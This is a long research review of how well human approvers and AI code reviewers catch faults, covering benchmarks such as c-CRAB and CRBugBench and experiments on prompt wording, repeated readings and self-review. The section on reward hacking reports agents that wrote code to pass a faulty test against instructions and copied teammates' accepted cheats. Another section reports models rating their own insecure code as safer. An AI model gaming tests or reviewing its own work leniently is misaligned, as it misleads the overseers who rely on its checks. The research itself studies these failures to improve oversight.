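When harmful requests are more common than rejections, the approval rate limits the share of harmful requests that a person can catch. If 10% of requests were harmful, a person who rejected 2.8% of all requests could catch at most 28% of the harmful ones. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests, so we could conclude from the approval rate alone that they approved some harmful actions only if more than 3% of requests were harmful.

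### Evidence that would distinguish them

The easiest way to distinguish the two reviewers in the table would be to check the requests they rejected. Among 28 rejections, an expert would find about eight harmful requests if the reviewer was careful and probably none if the reviewer was random. This check wouldn't measure the catch rate, though. If a user rejected one of ten harmful requests and nothing else, every rejection would be correct, but the catch rate would be only 10%.

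To estimate the catch rate, experts would also have to examine approved requests, which takes far more work because so few are harmful. A random sample of 500 approvals from each reviewer would contain about one harmful request for the careful reviewer and five for the random one. Sampling more heavily from deletions and other risky actions would help. The experts would also need to know what the user had asked for, since a deletion that is a mistake in one session can be exactly what the user wanted in another.

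Logs could show whether people reject risky kinds of request more often than safe ones, as Salerno and colleagues' respondents claimed to do. Response times are useful mainly when they are very short. Someone who approves a long, unfamiliar command in half a second has not read it, but a ten-minute delay isn't evidence of careful reading, because the person may have been doing something else.

Planting harmful requests is a more direct test of attention. Anthropic's experiment did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, which is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate for ordinary requests. The testers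 were probably not clicking entirely at random, because they refused the dangerous command over four times as often as Claude Code's users refuse ordinary requests, although these were different people in a different setting.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is a likely reason for the drop. But testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more requests, so those who saw a dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers could give every tester the same number of requests and randomize the position of the dangerous one.

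Developers might do better on their own projects, where they have something to lose, but they might also do worse, because real harmful requests are often less obvious than the planted ones. In the deletion plan, the user would approve a series of routine steps and then see a request to delete the files on a list, which is what they had asked for. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was promoting an automated alternative to manual approval. Still, an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe had a similar result. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

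A company could repeat Anthropic's test in its developers' everyday work, because changing only the text of a request puts no files at risk. It could also plant unusual but harmless requests to check whether people refuse the dangerous ones only because they look unfamiliar.

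## How many known faults AI reviewers find

Published catch rates for AI reviewers range from about 1% to 80%. Researchers differ in what they count as a fault and as finding one, and some tested much newer models than others. In a large test from October 2026, the best model found 64% of the bugs that had escaped human review in open-source projects. On written instructions for agents, which no compiler or test can check, three AI reviewers recovered less than 4% of the concerns that people had raised, though this doesn't mean they missed 96% of the faults.

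### How a benchmark works

A benchmark for AI reviewers is a collection of past code changes, each with a list of problems that a good review should mention. Researchers restore the project to its state at the time of the review, remove anything that would give away the later fix, and let the AI reviewer comment. Someone then decides whether any comment describes a problem on the list.

Early benchmarks made this decision by comparing wording, which works badly. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, describe a function that would crash on a certain malformed input. A human reviewer and OpenAI's Codex both pointed out the problem, but their comments scored 0 out of 100 on a standard measure of shared phrases. Many newer benchmarks use a language model as the judge instead. Running the code would be more objective, but Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey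 of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, found little use of this approach in 104 papers published between 2015 and 2025.

The source of the list of known faults matters even more. Suppose a change has ten faults, and human reviewers pointed out four of them and left four other comments about taste. An AI reviewer finds six of the ten faults, including two that the human reviewers had pointed out. It has caught 60% of the faults, but if the list is made from the human comments, it has found only two of eight, or 25%.

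These benchmarks also can't show whether an AI reviewer is better than a person, because human reviewers automatically score 100% on a list of their own comments and zero on a list of bugs they let through.

### Faults that people pointed out

Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 comments that people had left on 671 pull requests. They kept a comment only if a language model could turn it into a test that failed on the original code and passed on the corrected version, and if a coding agent could fix the problem after reading the comment. The remaining 234 comments make up the benchmark c-CRAB. To score an AI reviewer, the researchers gave its comments to the same coding agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), and ran the tests on the revised code.

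In March 2026, Claude Code passed 32% of the tests, Devin 25%, the open-source PR-Agent 23% and Codex 20%. All four together passed about 40%.

The rule is strict because a tool must suggest the right repair as well as notice the problem. In one case, a person objected that a database field limited to 200 characters would run out of space and asked for a field without a limit. Claude Code noticed the same problem but suggested a higher limit, and the test failed. Only 42 of the 234 tests run the program, and the rest inspect its text. Claude Code, Codex and PR-Agent each scored 38% on those 42.

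Zhang and colleagues did not calculate precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that match a known problem. They read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests and judged 84% useful. A tool can therefore score low on c-CRAB and still make good comments, since many of the tools' comments raise valid points that the human reviewers did not.

Scores are much higher on Martian's *Code Review Bench*, where the strongest tool reached 73% to 77%, according to Yang, He and Zhou's study of reviews of agent instruction files. The benchmark's fixed test uses 50 pull requests from five open-source projects. People selected comments describing the issues a reviewer should catch, 173 in total according to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*. A language model then judges whether a tool has described the same underlying issue, even if it suggests a different fix.

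The more forgiving rule and the hand-picked issues probably explain much of the difference from c-CRAB. The 73% to 77% range is also from the best of many tools. On the leaderboard of 3 June 2026, the fifth-placed tool out of 20 had a recall of 52% and a precision of 45%. Martian warns that tools may have seen these pull requests in training.

Martian therefore also tracks review bots on new pull requests, where it measures recall as the share of the developer's later fixes that the bot had suggested. This can overstate how many faults a bot finds, since developers fix some problems only because the bot mentioned them, and a fault that everyone missed isn't counted. If a bot finds three of ten faults and the developer fixes those three and one other, the bot's recall is 75% although its catch rate is 30%.

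Most benchmarks cover a single review of a single version. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MCR-Bench, built from 2,269 reviews in which programmers revised their code in response to comments. A language model extracted the faults from the human comments, and experienced developers checked the results. The AI reviewer has to find the faults and track whether each is new, still open, resolved or reintroduced. Models were only modestly good at finding faults, often got the status wrong for those they found, and did worse as the number of rounds grew. They lost track of earlier faults or confused resolved ones with new ones. A reviewer of a plan that an agent has revised several times would face the same task.

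MCR-Bench leaves out pull requests that were later found to have caused a bug, so it concentrates on faults that people can catch. Other researchers deliberately collect faults that people missed.

### Faults that escaped review

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, on 174 escaped bugs. The models found 18% to 33% of the bugs, with a precision of 3% to 5%. This precision understates how many of the comments were correct, because each pull request has only one known bug. A reviewer who makes ten correct comments, one of them about that bug, has a precision of 10%. The model that judged the comments considered 48% to 84% of them useful, depending on the reviewer.

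For *CR-Bench-v2*, published in November, Pereira and colleagues replaced precision with this usefulness rate and used three models as judges. They also added two smaller models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B (2026) and GPT-OSS 20B (2025), and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 still found the most known bugs, at 34% and 33%. Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged it by comment quality would badly overestimate how many bugs it finds.

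*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of results for newer models. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects. Half involve a bug that a human reviewer caught before the code was merged, and half involve a bug that was reported and fixed afterwards. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and found that 37 were real and detectable. The AI reviewers could explore the project and run code, and they ranked their findings by severity. Three models then voted on whether a finding matched the known bug.

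| Model | Human-caught bugs, first five findings | Escaped bugs, first five findings | Escaped bugs, first finding only | Findings per review of an escaped bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 80% | 64% | 36% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 66% | 49% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59% | 36% | 27% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 55% | 33% | 21% | 3.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 43% | 23% | 18% | 3.2 |

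All ten models in the study did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught than on bugs they had missed, by 15 to 23 percentage points. A benchmark built only from human review comments is therefore likely to overstate how many of the missed bugs an AI reviewer would find.

Anthropic's Opus models got much better at catching escaped bugs in five months, partly by reporting more findings. Opus 5's catch rate was 28 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's when counting each model's first five findings, but only 9 points higher when counting just the first. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so it can't show how many of the additional findings were wrong.

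The CRBugBench paper compares Opus 5's average of 72% with 50% for people. The 50% mostly reflects the researchers' decision to include equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs they had missed. The researchers found similar numbers of each while collecting them, but those numbers depended partly on their sampling and filters.

The researchers also built 800 tasks from two very large code collections at one company, where the models performed up to 25.5% worse. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the change, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. This difference explained about a fifth of the drop in performance. Another possible reason is that the models' training data included later fixes to popular open-source projects, whereas it could not have included fixes to the company's private code.

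The newest results on security flaws come from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*. They tested eight leading models on 265 changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into nine major systems, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol (both 2026) found the most.

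### Why the scores differ

| Benchmark | Known problems | What counts as finding one | Best single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-CRAB, March 2026 | Human comments that a test can check | A coding agent can fix the code from the review | 32% |
| Code Review Bench, mid-2026 | Selected comments | A model finds the same issue in the review | 73–77% |
| CR-Bench-v2, November 2026 | Escaped bugs | A model finds the known bug in the review | 34% |
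| CRBugBench, October 2026 | Human-caught and escaped bugs | Most of three models find the known bug in the first five findings | 72% |

CR-Bench-v2 appeared after CRBugBench but tested older models. Both benchmarks included GPT-5-mini, which found about a third of the escaped bugs in each. This suggests that the two sets of bugs are similarly hard and that newer models account for much of the difference between 34% and Opus 5's 64%. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5-mini could explore the whole project in CRBugBench, while in CR-Bench-v2 it saw only the change but could revise its review.

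Developers also choose how readily a reviewer objects. OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to avoid false alarms first and to find more bugs second. It wants findings that score well on this formula:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer needs 5 minutes to check a finding and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching the bug saves an hour, the finding is worth reporting when it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves only 10 minutes, the chance must exceed 75%. A reviewer that follows this rule will leave many suspected minor faults unreported, and a benchmark will count them as misses. In c-CRAB, Codex left 1.8 comments per pull request and Claude Code left 7.3, which may help explain why Codex scored lowest.

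All four benchmarks in the table score reviewers on their comments, not on whether they would block the change. In 163 reviews in *More Effort or a Different Model?*, AI reviewers named a specific concern about how the code worked but still approved the faulty change. If that concern was the actual fault, a benchmark that scores comments would count the fault as found, but a system that merges whatever the AI approves would let it through.

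### Written instructions for agents

The closest published case to plan review is a study of instruction files by Yang, He and Zhou, who examined 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 projects. About a third were openly written with AI help. Two thirds only added instructions, so reviewers had no earlier version to compare them with.

Two people checked each concern that reviewers had raised by looking at whether the author later changed the text, how the author replied, and whether the claim was true. They dropped 25 concerns and kept 1,962. The researchers then restored 446 of the pull requests, which contained 1,912 of the concerns, and ran three AI reviewers with access to the whole project. Two human judges counted a concern as recovered only if they could quote a passage of the AI review that raised the same point in the same direction.

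OpenCode, an open-source coding agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro, found 3.9% of the concerns. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 found 1.3%. All three models date from 2026. In 78% of the pull requests, none of the tools found any of the concerns.

| What the person objected to | Concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
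| A factual error | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Content with no practical value | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A command or link that would not work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| A rule that should not exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Outdated content | 69 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| A reference to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Yang, He and Zhou conclude that AI reviewers can sometimes check a claim against an outside fact but almost never catch problems that require judgement, such as a rule that isn't worth having. The counts only partly support this. OpenCode and Claude Code did about as well on rules that should not exist as on factual errors. No tool found any of the 38 invented references, even though a reviewer with access to the whole project can check, for example, whether a folder exists. OpenCode praised one file for its correct folder structure, although the human reviewer had objected that the file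 mentioned a folder that didn't exist.

Another of the study's examples is less convincing. Codex and Claude Code both told an author that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support. The researchers treat this claim as made up because the right answer was Java 21. But Java 25 is a real long-term support release from September 2025, so the tools may have applied current knowledge to an older change.

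A more serious objection is that the list contains only the concerns people happened to raise, and the study did not measure how many of the tools' other comments were right. The study also has no human baseline. At Lucent, reviewers of the same code rarely reported the same fault, so a second person reading these instruction files might also have found only a small share of the first person's concerns. The concerns the tools missed were not all trivial, though. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that every tool missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one tool found.

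The tools may also not have been checking the instructions for these faults. The researchers used each product's ordinary review command, and most of the pull requests included files other than the instructions. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals that never discussed the instructions. Yang, He and Zhou attribute the tools' ranking to effort, not ability, which makes it hard to accept their view that the task itself causes the low ceiling. Reviewers told to look for missing rules and unsupported claims might do considerably better.

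In c-CRAB, Claude Code recovered ten times as large a share of human comments on code, partly because the studies selected comments differently. For c-CRAB, Zhang and colleagues kept only 18% of their original comments, all of them checkable, while Yang, He and Zhou kept nearly all the concerns they had identified. Claude Code passed 75 of c-CRAB's tests, so if it had matched none of the discarded comments, it would have recovered under 6% of the original 1,313. The true share is probably higher, and many of the discarded comments were questions or praise that no reviewer should have to reproduce. Still, the gap between code and prose is likely to be much smaller than tenfold.

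Plans may be easier to review than instruction files because the reviewer can compare a plan with the user's request. In the deletion plan, the user asked to remove files that nobody uses, but step 3 substitutes files that nobody has modified. A reviewer with access to the project could check whether those files are in use by looking for programs that read them. A missing backup step would be more like the 648 concerns about missing content, and the best tool found 4% of those.

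### Research proposals

Judging a research proposal also means judging a plan before anyone has carried it out. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people agree an estimated 77% of the time.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 70%. So the model was probably worse than people, but it's less clear that it was better than guessing. Guessing would score at least as well about 4% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several models would get such a score by luck is higher.

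Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, scored below it. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a result slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers worse proposals. It would take several hundred pairs to reliably distinguish a model that agrees with experts 60% of the time from one that agrees 70%. Still, the rerun gives some reason to doubt that the rapid improvement in finding bugs extends to judging proposals, where no later bug fix shows who was right.

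## Experiments that vary one factor for AI reviewers

Language models, like people, tend to miss more faults in longer programs, and an earlier verdict or the wording of the task can change their decisions. But the causes differ, so the remedies may too. A person can get tired, forget an earlier file or want to avoid an argument with a colleague. A model's verdict depends on its training, the text it receives and some randomness in how it writes its answer. Having a model read the same code several times can greatly increase the share of faults it catches. Some other changes seem to improve an AI reviewer but mostly make it object more often, to sound code as well as faulty code.

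### Length and position

In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), models judged whether programs had a required property. The base model recognised 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines, but only 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Its accuracy on sound programs stayed fairly steady, so it was approving more faulty programs as length increased, not simply guessing. Further training on records of how bugs unfold, combined with reasoning before each answer, raised the two figures to 91.7% and 57.1%, still a steep decline. Longer programs may also have subtler faults, so length may not explain all of the decline.

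*WitnessGym* (2026) reduces this problem by using a single type of bug, a reversed condition, in 400 cases, 100 at each of four lengths of surrounding code. Coding agents had to write a test that exposed the bug. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of the cases with the shortest code and 52% of those with the longest. The success rate of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 36 percentage points. Writing such a test also requires setting up the conditions that trigger the bug, so some agents may have noticed the bug in the longer cases but failed at the setup.

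*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much steeper decline, which is poor evidence about the effect of length. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.657 on changes of under 10 lines and 0.043 on changes of over 150 lines, on a 0-to-1 scale combining catch rate and precision. But the artificial bugs were all in changes of at most 40 lines, and all the longer changes came from real projects. The score could have dropped because real bugs are harder to find, or because the researchers extracted the list of real bugs automatically.

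*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' successful attempts usually stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). This result has a similar weakness, because hard bugs take longer to fix, so a long attempt may be a sign of a hard bug rather than the reason the agent failed. The researchers therefore also gave models all the relevant files at once and padded the input to 64,000 tokens. The models then made basic mistakes, such as editing the wrong file or describing changes to code that didn't exist.

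A flaw's position in a file also affects detection, at least for some older models. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) concluded that models can be "lost in the end", meaning they overlook security flaws late in a file. Its second experiment spread the flaws evenly across positions and file sizes, because they are unevenly distributed in real files. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) found that detection also fell sharply when many harmless changes shared one context. None of these experiments varied the number of files separately from the amount of text.

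People may review large changes badly because they spend too little time or can't keep all the parts in mind. A model receives the whole text and doesn't get bored, but it can fail to connect the relevant lines among a lot of other text. Rest would help a tired person but not a model. Dividing the material could help both, but it would hide a delocalised fault if the related parts ended up in different pieces. If a model reviewed steps 1 to 6 of the deletion plan separately from steps 7 to 12, it would never see the wrong definition and the deletion together.

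### Reasoning and repeated readings

The effect of more reasoning is hard to isolate. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, the improved results came from reasoning and extra training together. Reasoning also caused a new kind of failure, in which some models used up their output allowance on programs of 201 to 400 lines before reaching a verdict. A larger allowance or a shorter program would fix this.

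The evidence for repeated reading is better. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used small Python programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5. All passed the tests that Haiku could see, but 110 failed a larger hidden set. GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times, starting afresh each time, and Dong counted a program as flagged if Terra reported a problem serious enough to block it in any of the eight readings.

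A single reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs on average, and eight readings caught 30.0%. The eighth reading still added almost two percentage points. But eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the sound programs. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 910 were sound and 110 were faulty. At these rates, eight readings of all 1,020 would flag 33 faulty programs and about 146 sound ones, so fewer than one in five of the flagged programs would be faulty.

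*SWR-Bench* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten reviews of each change and merge them into one. This raised the catch rate from about 14% to 30%. The published scores imply that precision stayed at about 17%, so the extra findings were about as reliable as the original ones.

Repeated readings help only if they differ. Dong also tested a Claude model with its randomness setting at zero. Its verdict varied on only 3 of the 110 faulty programs, so extra readings added almost nothing. Dong did not test this model and GPT-5.6 Terra at the same setting, so the Claude model may also have been more consistent regardless of the setting.

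In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), models that reviewed their own work twice in the session where they wrote it caught 22.7% of the errors, while models that reviewed it once caught 28.3%. Precision was also lower after two reviews, at 21.0% compared with 26.2%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers had to exclude one of the three single-review runs, but it gives no reason to think that asking a model "are you sure?" in the same conversation works as well as starting a fresh review.

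A person who rereads code remembers the first reading and may be tired of it. A model that starts fresh each time doesn't remember earlier readings, so its eight readings are more like those of eight rested reviewers with the same training. The extra readings can catch a problem that one reading missed by chance, but not one that the model never notices.

### Test results and other tools

How much a reviewer gains from running code should depend on what the output reveals. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six small models whether short Python and Java programs were correct. In one condition, the models also saw what each program returned for the examples in its task description. This lowered the false alarm rate by 1.5 percentage points. After Farrag corrected the benchmark's many wrong labels, the reduction was only 0.4 points, which could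 easily be chance. The models were already rejecting about 99% of the faulty programs, so the catch rate had little room to improve.

More thorough tests may help more. Farrag cites an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which five of six AI reviewers rejected fewer acceptable changes when they received official test results. With those results, two of them judged every change correctly.

Tools also help with comparisons that models do badly. Dong planted faults in 140 tables of scientific data, each with 120 rows. In four readings, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 46% of the faulty tables, and a checking program written from the data's documentation flagged 66%. Together they flagged 80%. The model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with shuffled values in one column. It did better when finding a fault required knowledge of the subject. In one table, it pointed out that three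 atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6.

A person might miss a duplicated row because nobody can remember 120 rows. The model missed the duplicates even though its input included every row, so a larger input would not have solved the problem. A few lines of code can compare all the rows.

### Model strength

A comparison between models can mislead because one model may catch more faults simply by objecting more often. Dong had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the same Python programs eight times and scored the reviews in two ways.

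| What counts as flagging a program | Terra, faulty programs | Terra, sound programs | Sonnet, faulty programs | Sonnet, sound programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A problem serious enough to block it | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any problem | 34.5% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

Sonnet looks nearly useless by the stricter count, but when every reported problem counts, it catches far more faults than GPT-5.6 Terra, though with more false alarms. The reviews are the same in both rows. Sonnet often reported a problem in a faulty program but rated it minor, so a company could change the result by changing which findings block a merge.

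Differences in how readily models report problems can make a small model look better than a large one. Kumar and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 29% of known problems and the larger Sonnet 4.6 caught 25%. Haiku also reported more findings, 186 compared with 135, but a smaller share of them were correct. The researchers suggested that Sonnet had a more cautious threshold for reporting. They used the same prompt for all the models, so the study can't show how Sonnet would have done if told to report more. The prompt came from a commercial review product made by a company that employs one of the researchers.

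Other results suggest that one model can be better than another at telling faulty code from sound code. In an exploratory comparison with four readings each, GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of Dong's faulty programs than GPT-5.6 Terra did, with almost the same false alarm rate. Astra used a high reasoning setting, so the newer model and the extra reasoning may both have contributed.

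### Project knowledge

An experienced developer already knows the project, but giving a model more text about it doesn't always help. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight models the same 100 pull requests with three amounts of information. The first was the change with a summary, the second added related code, and the third added outlines of the tests. All eight models scored lower overall with the most information than with the least. On problems that depended on surrounding code, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when it received that code.

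Length can't be the main reason, because the inputs grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens. Kumar attributes the result to the models failing to keep their attention on the changed lines. The added code may also not have been what they needed, since an automatic process selected it and the models could not search for anything else. The process also left out whole files that didn't fit. Pull requests in the full collection changed about 280 lines on average, so parts of the larger changes may have been missing. The overall score also combines the catch rate with penalties for invented and repeated findings, so a model could score lower without catching fewer problems.

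Well-chosen information can greatly improve how well AI reviewers find bugs. In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025), models looked for bugs that follow a known pattern. Given only the code, most did no better than guessing, which would score 25%. Given a short written rule about the pattern as well, Llama 4 scored 79.1%, and 92.2% of the code it flagged was faulty. An earlier fix for a similar bug also helped, but less reliably. Together with its surrounding code, the fix added an average of 13,200 tokens, some of which may have distracted the models. The rule told the models what kind of mistake to look for, which a reviewer of an ordinary change doesn't know.

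Bug reports have the same limitation. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that models were better at locating faulty lines in complex projects when they had the bug report, but no bug report exists yet when a change is first reviewed.

Sometimes a reviewer misses a fault because it doesn't know what the code was supposed to do. The first three models that Dong tested did not flag 57 of the 110 faulty programs in any reading. Two models later rated these cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the written task did not settle the right answer. Further readings sometimes flagged such programs anyway, but a clearer description would be more dependable. The billing template in the deletion plan is a similar case, because even a stronger model can't tell from the plan alone that the file is in use.

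### The author, the wording and earlier verdicts

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the text around the code influences a model. Eight models judged 435 pieces of C and C++ code with security flaws and 435 harmless counterparts. The researchers changed a sentence in the instructions and kept the code the same. The table shows how much the results of three commercial models changed when the sentence was alarming rather than reassuring. Each cell gives the change in catch rate, then the change in false alarm rate, both in percentage points.

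| Alarming and reassuring sentences | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author is a new junior developer, or a leading security engineer | −4, −6 | −1, −2 | +4, +3 |
| Missed flaws can cause a breach, or recognising safe code avoids delays | +21, +22 | +14, +19 | +20, +21 |
| Automated check found the code vulnerable, or safe | −9, −11 | +28, +32 | +4, +5 |

The two numbers in each cell are close, so the sentences changed how often the models objected without making them better at recognising flaws. A company that measured only catch rates would think the warning about breaches had improved its reviewer.

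Averaged over all eight models, the reassurance, a sentence about avoiding delays, lowered the catch rate by 25 points compared with neutral instructions, while the warning barely changed it. An instruction to keep work moving may therefore lower the catch rate by more than a warning can raise it.

GPT-5.2 unexpectedly caught fewer flaws when told that a check had found the code vulnerable. The author's reputation had little overall effect on the commercial models but a large one on some models with downloadable weights. The share of flaws that Llama 3.3 caught was 46 percentage points higher when the author was a first-time contributor than when the author was a long-standing one. The task was also very hard for these models. In the reputation tests, only about half of the code they flagged was vulnerable, which is what guessing would achieve. Models that are surer of their answers may be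 harder to sway.

A person may defer to a senior colleague because disagreeing could be embarrassing or hurt their career. A model has no career to protect, but it can still treat the author's reputation or an earlier verdict as evidence about the code. The problem is easier to fix in a model, because software can remove the author's name and earlier verdicts before the review starts, whereas human reviewers may already know who wrote the change.

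Instructions to look harder have a clearer effect. Dong added one sentence telling GPT-5.6 Terra to find what the visible tests did not cover. The catch rate rose by 30.9 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 20.7. Such an instruction may be worthwhile if someone can check the extra objections, but an agent that has to satisfy every objection would waste time and might damage sound code.

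A more accurate task description can reduce false alarms instead. In another experiment, Dong had the model review individual steps of scientific programs. When the instructions opened with the whole scientific problem, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct steps, sometimes because a step did not solve the whole problem. When the instructions named the step as the thing to review, this fell to 36.0%, but the catch rate also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

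Having to explain an objection may discourage people from objecting, but it seems to make models object more. In Farrag's experiment, models rejected 10.6% of programs labeled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain any fault and propose a fix. Many of the rejected programs had real defects that the benchmark had overlooked, and with corrected labels the figures were 3.7% and 5.9%. Asking for a fix may suggest to a model that the program has a fault. The explanations were still useful, because when the models correctly rejected a faulty program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests.

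A model can also abandon a correct objection when another model confidently disagrees. *Adversarial Review* describes a case in which a reviewer model approved a change and a critic model raised a real bug. The reviewer disagreed without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Later instructions required the models to cite specific code when settling disagreements. The system's overall score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, although those instructions also addressed a tendency to pile up speculative objections.

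### Reviewing their own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested in *Self-Attribution Bias* whether models are lenient towards their own work. Ten models rated code changes and other actions. The same action appeared either in a message from the user or as something the model had just written in the conversation, so any difference in ratings came from how it was presented.

Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve insecure code. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Telling a model "you wrote this" did not have the same effect.

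Leniency also made the ratings less informative, because it raised the scores of bad work more than those of good work. Working code scored higher than failing code in about 99% of comparisons when models rated it in a fresh conversation, but in 89% when they rated it immediately after writing it, in the same reply. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

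People may defend their own work out of pride or because they put effort into it, but the model's leniency depends on where the work appears in the conversation. Copying the work into a new conversation should therefore help. *Cross-Context Review* only partly supports this. Reviews in a separate session had a precision of 31.5%, compared with 26.2% in the original session, but they caught slightly fewer errors (27.1% compared with 28.3%). If leniency were the main problem, reviews in a separate session should have caught more.

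A developer who tests an AI reviewer only on code from other sources will not detect this bias. The reviewer could do well in the test and then judge its own work too leniently.

### How accepted cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up norms from seeing other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models. The agents were given programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test.

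When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of each other's code, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat made later agents less likely to copy it, but many still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated themselves, even though nearly all the cheats were labeled "rejected". In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

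Agents seem to copy cheats partly because an accepted cheat suggests that cheating is allowed. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing any example, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. A cheat in the record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why some copied it even after a rejection. People copy colleagues for both reasons, but they also care about fitting in, and the experiments give no reason to assume that the agents do.

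If rejected cheats spread because they show a method, a team could remove them from the shared record instead of labelling them. Starting a new agent may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. In one experiment, warnings from honest teammates reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record contained an accepted cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning.

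The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. These agents were writing code, not reviewing it, so the experiments don't show whether an AI reviewer becomes more lenient after seeing other reviewers approve bad work.

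## What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer, whether a person or a language model, usually catches some of the faults that the first one missed, but fewer than if the two missed faults independently, because a fault that is hard for one reviewer to find is often hard for the other. A different model will probably add more than a second reading by the same one, although models from competing companies also make many of the same mistakes.

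### The calculation for independent reviewers

Suppose each reviewer catches a share *p* of the faults, and one reviewer's success with a fault has no bearing on another's. Each reviewer misses a fault with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* reviewers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share that at least one of them catches is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each reviewer catches 40%, two together catch 64% and three catch 78%.

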